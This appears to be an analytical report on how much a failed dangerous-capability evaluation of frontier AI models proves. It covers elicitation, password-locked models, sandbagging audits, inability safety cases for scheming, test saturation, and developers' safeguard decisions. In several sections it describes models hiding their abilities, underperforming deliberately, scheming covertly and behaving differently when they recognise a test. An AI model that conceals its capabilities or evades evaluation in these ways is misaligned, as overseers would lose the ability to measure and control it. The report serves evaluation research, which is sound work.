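How much elicitation is enough depends on what the developer wants to rule out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do if an unfamiliar situation brought out behaviour the tests did not.

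For the first purpose, testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, so a reader can compare the skill and resources of the two groups. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists they represent and probably be more skilled. AISI adjusts its tests to the technical ability, subject knowledge and computing power of different attackers. The comparison is much harder if the developer publishes the model for download, because the testers then have to represent everyone who may ever work on it, including people with methods that do not exist yet. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test when better methods appear.

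A red team cannot serve the second purpose in the same way, because the model might act differently outside the test. Testers instead need a version of the model at least as dangerous as the real one could be, usually a copy they have trained to do the dangerous task as well as possible. The developer then has to argue that the training removed whatever might have held the model back.

Redwood Research describes several ways that argument can fail. Suppose the testers train the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test, the training may never correct it. Human graders may not recognise the model's best work, and a model that learns to imitate human experts may do worse than it would with its own methods. These problems grow as models become more capable than the people who train and grade them.

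A report needs different evidence for each of the two purposes. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a model that a well-resourced team could use in place of a scarce expert, so having biologists try to use the model that way was a sensible test. The same exercise would provide little evidence about whether a model might sabotage its developer's research unprompted.

### Testing the test with a known capability

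A reader can judge most of the effort to draw out a capability only indirectly. Testers can measure how well that effort works by running their usual procedure on positive controls, which are models they know have the capability. The share of these tests in which they find it is an estimate of the detection probability.

In hindsight, GPT-4 Turbo can serve as a positive control for Meta's original benchmark. It solved every memory-overwriting task when it had Naptime and ten attempts, so it had the skill, yet Meta's procedure scored it at 0.05. A similar score for a new model would therefore have been almost no evidence that the model lacked the skill.

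Researchers can also hide a capability deliberately. They train a model to perform poorly at a task unless the prompt contains a password, which lets them verify that the skill is still present. Other testers, without the password, then try to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, report that training on a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough to restore full performance. They warn that this may not work where good examples are unavailable, for instance when the model is better at the task than any human who could write them, which is when a developer would most like to know what its model can do.

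*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set two teams against each other. One team, at AISI and its partners, prepared five models, two of them set up to perform below their ability, and tried to make the five hard to tell apart. The second team had 160 hours of working time to identify which models were underperforming, without training any of them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

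Training worked well for raising scores, though. Training on a single correct example from the evaluation restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding ability, whereas prompting was unreliable. The team still struggled to classify the models because training sometimes improved the honest ones too. This is less of a problem for someone assessing a dangerous capability, who mainly needs to know how well the model can perform and can find that out without knowing why the first score was low.

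Two successes out of two are weak evidence that a procedure detects the capability reliably. If a procedure finds the capability in all of n independent controls, its detection probability is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that gives the upper bound for a test with no successes. For two controls, this lower bound is only 22%. A reader who starts from a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and uses that bound, should go down only to 16% after a negative result. It would take 29 controls without a miss to show that the detection probability is at least 90%. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate a detection rate, and their two controls came from the same underlying model, so they were not fully independent.

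The main limitation is that the real model may differ from the reference models, and more controls would not remove it. Taylor and colleagues think that planted underperformance may be easier to undo than underperformance a model develops by itself. They also used tasks with clear right answers, which planning a laboratory procedure lacks. Hidden skills also test only one cause of failure, so a procedure that reliably uncovers them may still miss a capability if the real model fails because its scaffold is clumsy or its token budget is too small. A developer could cover more of these causes by also running its procedure on a stronger model that is already over the threshold. If that model fails too, the test is too weak to clear a new one.

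### Models that hold back

A model may also score below its ability when nobody has planted a weakness. It may conceal what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, but more ordinary causes also lower the score. For example, training against harmful requests may leave a model reluctant to do dangerous work even after its developer has removed the refusals. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports something similar in the version without safeguards, which sometimes refused or underperformed.

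The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. This affects the detection probability only if a model performs differently when it recognises a test, so a comparison of scores is more useful for reading a negative result than a count of how often the model mentioned being tested. Not every model recognises a test. At the end of many of METR's automated runs with Codex, GPT-5 offered further help to a user who did not exist.

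Even a moderate chance that a model is holding back makes a good test much weaker. Suppose a test catches 90% of capable models that try, but 30% of capable models hold back and always fail. The test then catches 63% of all capable models. If the model had a 20% chance of being capable before the test, a negative result lowers that chance to 8.5%, compared with 2.4% if every model tried.

Outside evaluators may have to rely on the developer to judge whether a test drew out what the model can do. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks depended on assurances from the company. OpenAI confirmed that METR had not missed any important elicitation technique, and that there was no reason to think the model especially prone to hiding its capabilities. METR was right to disclose this, because readers need to know which part of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

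### Signs that the effort was too weak

Academic papers often omit these details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI to measure how far each paper's best model lagged behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers did not give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

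The reporting was poor whichever figure is closer to the truth. Of the papers whose full text the audit could examine, 18.4% gave a test date. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem before answering, 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% reported whether it had access to any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

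Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a better model or more effort. They found no tendency for papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models. The tests were not dangerous-capability evaluations, and developers testing their own new models are not using outdated ones. But a developer can leave out the same settings, and its readers would then be unable to tell whether the model was weak or the test was.

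The audit counts elicitation as weak if a paper used plain prompts or default effort when a scaffold was already available for that model family, or if it did not report reasoning or tool use. The checklist below adds the problems found in the other studies. Any of these signs should make a reader less confident in a negative result, but none is evidence that the model has the capability.

- The testers used a plain prompt or default settings, although better scaffolds for that family of models already existed.
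- The report does not give the exact version of the model, the date of the test, the tools available, or whether the reasoning mode was on.
- The model refused some tasks, and the testers counted the refusals as failures.
- Scores were still rising when the model reached its limit on tokens, steps, time or money, or the report does not state those limits.
- The model had one attempt at a task that a real attacker could repeat until it worked.
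- Nobody read the failed attempts to look for unclear instructions, broken tools, crashes, or correct answers that the grader rejected.
- The testers had less skill, time or computing power than the people they were standing in for.
- The developer published the model for download but did not test what further training could add.
- The model did much worse than the trend among earlier models would suggest, and the report does not explain why.
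- The testers never ran the procedure on a model known to have the capability, or they did and it failed.

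## From the test to the danger it stands for

A model can fail a well-run test and still be dangerous, because evaluators rarely test the dangerous act. They use safe, measurable proxy tasks and infer from a low score that the model could not help with the act itself. Researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the standard version, in which the developer claims that the model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction.

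Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through such an argument for cyber attack. They begin with a threat, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure. They then identify the capabilities the threat requires, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. For each capability they choose proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, which involve finding a string of text hidden in a prepared system. Finally they compare the model's score with a threshold, the score expected of a more skilled attacker they call a "cybersecurity apprentice". If the model scores lower, the developer concludes that it cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues start with the least sophisticated attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely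 to help with harder ones.

### Where the argument can fail

The score is evidence for only one step of this argument. The other steps rest on assumptions, and Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers should publish and defend those assumptions.

One assumption is that the developer has thought of every relevant threat. Goemans and colleagues separate familiar kinds of cyber attack, which experts can list, from new kinds, which may be impossible to foresee. They rely on monitoring after release to catch the new ones. Even the list of familiar attacks may be incomplete, because governments keep some methods secret. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify its list of threats from human attackers if its experts understood the field as well as the attackers do. They are much less hopeful about justifying such a list for an AI system acting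 on its own, which might notice routes that humans miss.

The developer also assumes that the threat requires the capabilities it tested. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended heavily on this assumption. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google argued that a scheming model would need both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked one or the other. Showing that a model lacks either capability is enough if harm requires both, but a lack of stealth is no protection if the model can do harm without it.

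Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show how often a saboteur could get such a change past ordinary controls. But one good counterexample is enough to refute Google's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm at all.

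The same reviewers judged that Google's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on Google's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that Gemini would lack them in actual use. They expressed these judgments in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They had also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps correct a developer's optimism but is not a neutral starting point.

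A proxy task has the same weakness if a model can do the real act without the skill that the task measures. Suppose a test catches 90% of the models that have the skill, and no harmless model passes. If half of all dangerous models don't need the skill, the test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a negative result lowers a 20% chance of danger to 12%. Perfect elicitation would lower it only to 11%, so the evaluators would gain far more from a better proxy than from better elicitation on this one.

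Grading can further weaken the link between a test and the danger it stands for. Anthropic says that the automatic grader in its DNA-screening test may reject some workable designs and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus. A low score on that test is therefore poor evidence that the model could not do the real task.

To justify the threshold, evaluators have to measure how well people of different skill levels do on the same tasks without the model, but study participants may be less determined than real attackers. A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to choose tasks its model does badly on. Scoring skills separately can also miss what a model could achieve by combining several moderate skills.

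### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) were more pessimistic in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, but they held that behavioural tests cannot establish the most it can do. A model that fails may succeed later with better tools or further training, and one that narrowly fails every part of a task may learn the missing parts from material in its prompt. One of their examples was GPT-4 Turbo's much higher score with Naptime.

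Researchers have since answered part of this. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that there was no principled way to tell whether testers had drawn out a model's full ability. Evaluators can now estimate how often their procedure succeeds by trying it on models with deliberately hidden skills, and OpenAI has trained a model to be as dangerous as it could, then measured the result. Kaur says it is an overcorrection to call safety benchmarks worthless, and asks developers to report every result alongside the claim it supports.

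Barnett and Thiergart had also conceded that tests could in principle assess human misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at getting dangerous help from a model. The results would then give an upper limit on what those attackers could do, which is what a developer needs for many decisions.

Their argument remains stronger for threats that nobody has thought of and for models that act on their own. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current models were very unlikely to be able to underperform deliberately. Two years later, Barrett and colleagues wrote that one gap in Google's case was the lack of proof that Gemini had not deliberately underperformed.

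In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. Paragraph 4 does not support the idea that an unjustified assumption shows a model to be dangerous. A government could still adopt the proposal as a decision about how much risk to accept, much as Article 10(6) lets an importing state act on incomplete information.

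### Tests that are easier than the danger

Evaluators can draw a strong inference from a model's failure on a test that is easier than the real act, provided that any attacker would have to be able to pass it. Anthropic reasoned this way about a set of hacking challenges in 2025. It wrote that a model without the skills they tested was unlikely to carry out attacks by itself or to be much help to experts (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

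Suppose that 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass an easy test. If we start with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, a fail lowers that chance to 0.6%. Failing a more realistic test, which 70% of dangerous models and no harmless ones pass, would lower it only to 7%. But a pass on the easy test is weak evidence of danger and raises the chance only to 29%. Once models improve and 95% of harmless ones pass, a pass leaves the chance at about 21%, and the test provides almost no further information.

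Several biology tests have reached this point. Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks would be notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also scored far above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Low scores on these tests would have been good evidence that the model could not help someone make a known weapon. The high scores do not prove that it can, but the tests no longer provide evidence that it can't, and Anthropic treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold.

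Anthropic describes its RNA design test for the higher CB-2 threshold as "necessary but insufficient". Mythos 5.1 did as well as the best human participants, so the test can no longer support a negative finding either. This is partly why Anthropic's conclusion depends so much on a few human experts.

In cybersecurity, evaluators have replaced tests that became too easy. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a newer set from June to August 2026. The newer set can measure progress again, but the lower score does not mean Astra is less capable than the first score showed. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity.

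Critics complain that developers count failure on an easy test as evidence of safety, but whenever a model passes, they call the test too easy and build a harder one. Models could then match experts on every existing test while decision makers still found the evidence of danger too weak to act on.

The developers are right that passing an easy test is weak evidence of danger. But the complaint is fair when a developer keeps its reassuring conclusion after losing the evidence for it. Anthropic said that one biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, was saturated for Claude Sonnet 3.7, meaning that scores were too high to be informative, and that the benchmark could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. According to Stein-Perlman, the company's report on Claude 4 did not mention this and said only that the models were below the benchmark's threshold.

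Anthropic is more open about a similar case in its card for Mythos 5.1. A version without safeguards scored within the range the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That is consistent with paragraph 4, as long as nobody takes "inconclusive" to mean that the model is below the threshold. But if Anthropic would have accepted a low score as reassuring, the test could only have counted as evidence that the model is below the threshold.

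Developers sometimes stop using the tests. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast its research was progressing. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the evaluations of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a broader change in Anthropic's policy in February 2026, away from yes-or-no thresholds and towards overall judgments of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Anyone comparing negative findings from different months should therefore check that they refer to the same threshold.

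### Whether company reports explain their conclusions

Stein-Perlman's 2025 review examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that most did not explain how the scores supported the conclusions. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and came close to saturating the fourth. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why it thought they could not do so yet. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. OpenAI said its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges, but did not say what score would have been high enough to worry about. One of its systems had solved 70% of them.

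A conclusion can be correct even when its explanation is missing. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial used models of this generation, and the models had no significant effect on the main outcome. High scores on written tests evidently did not predict well whether a novice would succeed in the laboratory. The companies could have made that argument, and readers could then have asked how large an effect the evidence ruled out.

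Late-2026 reports are better in some respects. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives the notable score for each automated biology test and explains that these tests cannot settle the question without human evaluations. It also lists four weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying for CB-2, including unreliable accounts of published findings and badly calibrated technical advice. A critic can now dispute whether a well-resourced team could work around them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also explains what its Critical threshold means in practice, but for a positive finding.

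Readers still cannot tell what evidence would have reversed some of the negative findings. Anthropic does not say what expert ratings would have put Mythos 5.1 at CB-2. For AI research, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they dramatically accelerated progress. But it removed many of its measurements of acceleration from the public version of the August report, so outsiders cannot check that part of the finding.

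Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found this problem across the industry. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The cards that Simula reviewed from OpenAI and Google had similar limitations. Google's framework has promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" since September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Such determinations would separate the evidence from the decision, but the promise does not show that the reports include them.

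### Comparing a model with its predecessors

Paragraph 5 of Annex III calls for considering a modified organism's risks in the context of those posed by its unmodified parent. The closest equivalent for AI is to compare a new model with the tools and models that people already have. This is sensible because a model that only repeats what a textbook explains equally well adds little danger. The comparison can also save effort. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment.

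But an unmodified maize plant often has a long record of safe use, and it will be much the same plant in ten years. An earlier AI model may be only a few months old, with no such record, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with only the internet, and that each new model raises the figure by three percentage points. A developer that raises an alarm only when a model adds at least five points over the previous one would never raise one, yet after five releases 20% of novices would succeed.

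A comparison with an older model also repeats any error in that model's assessment. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, the risk from the model's own unintended behaviour, as "very low", partly because it had given Claude Fable 5 that rating and found nothing newly concerning. By September it had raised its rating of this risk to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain. Anthropic also supported its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 by arguing that the model had not significantly improved on Mythos 5's weaknesses. Yet in the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic had called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

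Some companies also compare themselves with competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a clause on marginal risk in OpenAI's framework because it makes the amount of risk the company will tolerate depend on what other companies do. Holding back a model may prevent little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can grow without any company exceeding its own limit.

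Paragraph 5 does not require assessors to subtract the parent's risk and ignore it. Evaluators can compare a model with the best existing alternative to see what this release adds. They can also compare it with a fixed baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI, to see how much risk has accumulated.

### One model, one set of tools, one kind of access

Paragraph 6 requires case-by-case assessment. According to the text from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the information assessors need may vary with the organism, its intended use and the environment likely to receive it. For AI, this suggests that a negative result applies to a particular version of a model with a particular set of tools and kind of access.

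Even the version tested can be hard to establish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with running its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. In Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the summary says that all the evaluations in the section used the final version, but the detailed account says that several scores came from an earlier version without safeguards.

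How testers access a model can affect which model they are measuring. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who did not check the log could have mistaken Opus 4.8's failures for Fable 5's.

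Developers can also change what users can access after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A July test of the public product would no longer show what users could get from it, but a test of the underlying model without safeguards would still be valid.

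New tools raise a similar problem. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the same model. An evaluation that gave Astra a few hours on each task would be weak evidence about an agent that can keep working for weeks.

Developers do not need to repeat every test after every change, and paragraph 6 allows the amount of information to vary. But they need a reason to think the old result still applies. Barrett and colleagues describe a rule in Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro: if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test will not reach the corresponding danger level. This forecast about untested models is reasonable only if the margin is larger than the progress Google expects in that time.

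### How a negative result ages

A negative result can become outdated even if the model never changes, because people find better ways to use it. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test with a threshold of 50%, and better tools raise its score by two points a month. The model would reach the threshold in ten months. Evaluators will rarely know the rate exactly, but they can estimate it from how much new tools have improved older models and set a date for repeating the test.

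A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can respond when a result no longer holds. Goemans and colleagues want it to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when new threats appear, and have a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. They admit that harm may occur before the developer responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Barrett and colleagues add that developers should state in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

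These measures mostly fail once anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot recall the copies and may not see how people use them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators also lose their main advantage over attackers, who can remove the safeguards and retrain the model. The same is true if someone steals the weights, so a negative result for a private model can depend on the developer's security.

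A finding about a hosted model may need to hold only until the next review, perhaps six months away, but one about a downloadable model has to hold for as long as people keep using and improving copies of it. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight before such a release. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible showed what a capable attacker could do with 2025 methods, but not with later ones.

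A developer cannot assume that progress elsewhere will make its own downloadable model irrelevant. An old model matters less if attackers can get the same help from a better one, but a newer model that blocks dangerous requests is no substitute for an older one without restrictions. No one can know how much future tools will add to what today's weights can do, and under the Annex III rule a developer should not take that uncertainty to mean that the tools will add nothing. It can allow for the uncertainty by requiring a wider margin below the threshold for a model whose weights it plans to publish than for one it can withdraw.

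## What developers do when they cannot rule a capability out

Paragraph 4 of Annex III limits what assessors may infer from a gap in knowledge, and paragraph 8(f) lists what governments can do about it. If the level of risk is uncertain, they may request "further information on the specific issues of concern", manage the risk, or monitor the organism in the receiving environment. They can also combine these options. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Monitoring of LMOs released into the environment* notes that monitoring can run alongside risk management.

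An AI developer has similar options. It can run more tests, add safeguards or limit who gets the model, and watch how people use it after release.

More testing helps only if the result could change the decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%, and it puts that chance at 20%. If a test catches half of all capable models, a negative result would lower the developer's estimate only to 11%, so the developer has no reason to wait for that test before deciding.

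Monitoring has a different weakness. If a developer watches its users for six months and sees no one trying to build a weapon, that is another negative result, and its weight as evidence depends on how likely the monitors were to notice an attempt. They might miss an attacker who spreads innocent-looking questions over several accounts.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this.

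Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an uplift trial, which was unusual at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven leading developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic assessed at the same time, averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The table compares the two models on this trial and on two long virology tasks, using figures from Anthropic's system card.

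| Test | Anthropic's limits | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in weapons planning | acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Protections at release | | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still declined to clear the model because the uplift was so close to the limit.

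The small groups justify that caution. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points around the averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups, and 11 points for Sonnet 4. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift is 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4 and 1.1 to 2.6 for Sonnet 4. An equivalence test with a limit of 2.8 would clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, which matches Anthropic's decision. If the figures are instead 95% margins of error for the averages, the test would clear neither model, because Sonnet 4's interval would reach about 3.0.

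The upper limit in this trial was flawed because no model could have exceeded it. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with Opus 4 would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic's alternative limit, a raw gain of 80 points, was also out of reach because only 75 points were left to gain. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave the question open.

Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4 is harder to defend on the virology tasks alone. Both scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own rule required additional evaluation, but in the card it reassures readers that the model stayed below the upper limit. Staying below that limit shows only that the tasks did not establish danger. Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. However, the uplift trial used an earlier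 version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

Test results were only part of Anthropic's reason for using ASL-3. Its policy at the time required the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so failing to rule the capability out was enough to require them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to protect its next most advanced model this way whether or not it needed to, so that it could practise before the protections became essential.

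The protections included classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to add moderately to its computing costs and to block some legitimate requests. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

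Anthropic used all three responses in paragraph 8(f). It kept testing Opus 4, added safeguards, and monitored use. It also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests cleared the model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an article for Epoch AI, quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional".

### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

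Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

The test results were mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than earlier OpenAI models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On questions about knowledge that specialists rarely write down, it scored above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates but fell short of the experts' consensus answers. It was no better than its predecessors at troubleshooting virology experiments.

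SecureBio found a clearer gain on ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while the older model o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. But another problem with the tests understated the agent's ability. Partway through, it began answering after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long search, and its scores on two other question sets fell below o3's.

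OpenAI explained its decision by noting that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several small gains could together push a model over it. This reasoning takes into account the cumulative gain, which a developer could miss by comparing each model only with the last one.

The safeguards mostly affect legitimate users. A filter that withholds pathogen protocols from attackers also withholds them from graduate students. Seven outside experts who tried a version without refusals thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They also found that it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

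NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

Google made a comparable decision in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer. Google found that the model's knowledge of some stages of weapons development was enough to reach an early-warning level, which is below the capability threshold. It released the model with added safeguards and continued testing. Google also reported that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the new safeguards may not have been the cause.

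A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a framework's final threshold can assign it to an intermediate early-warning level. A commentary on gentic.news argues that a framework with only a final threshold biases companies towards concluding "not crossed", and that intermediate levels would counter this. They would help, but a weak test can also fail to detect that a model has reached an intermediate level.

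### From "cannot rule out" to a positive finding

One such doubt was resolved in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI had found that its GPT-5.6 models did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

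On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out such capabilities in its next model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion less than a day earlier, after a few days of strong results. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all the model's agentic work for dangerous actions, including during training, and planned tests with government agencies. About a month later, it released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating.

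If OpenAI had waited for a definite finding before tightening security, it would have spent part of that month using a dangerous model under weaker controls. But one correct alarm does not show how often such alarms are correct. To find that out, someone would have to follow up on every model that a developer could not clear.

All four developers strengthened safeguards after their models scored well. They had also been unsure about the limits of earlier models, but had released those with lighter protections. The new scores were evidence that danger was more likely. These cases therefore do not support adding safeguards whenever anything is unknown, a policy that would apply to every model.

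### Which decisions still depend on a negative finding

By late 2026 developers had stopped relying on negative findings for several of the lower thresholds. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic have concluded about recent models.

| Model | Capabilities the developer treats as present | Thresholds the developer considers uncrossed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, High in AI self-improvement | Critical in biology and chemistry, Critical in AI self-improvement |
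| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry | Critical in biology and chemistry, High in AI self-improvement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 (help with known weapons) | CB-2 (help with new weapons), automated AI research |

Anthropic's November findings for Mythos 5.2 were also negative for CB-2 and for automated AI research.

OpenAI's wording has become firmer. In 2025 it said it was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, and it used almost the same sentence for GPT-5. For GPT-6.2 it "determined" that both models meet the High threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A reader who sees only "High" cannot tell whether it is a precaution or a finding, so a report should state which.

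A negative finding affects a developer's decision only if the developer would have acted differently after a positive one. Anthropic restricts some biological capabilities even though it considers the CB-2 threshold uncrossed, so less depends on that finding than the threshold suggests. Similarly, Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models are Critical in biology but is not confident, and would worry more if OpenAI did not already rate them Critical in cybersecurity. This reasoning is partly right, since protecting the weights from theft guards against both dangers, but a filter for hacking requests does not stop someone who wants help with a biological virus.

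Negative findings matter most for automated AI research, where the main risk comes from the developer's own use of the model and limits on customers do not reduce it. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Anthropic also restricts customers. Its card for Fable 5 describes a safeguard that passes some requests about developing frontier language models to a weaker Opus model.

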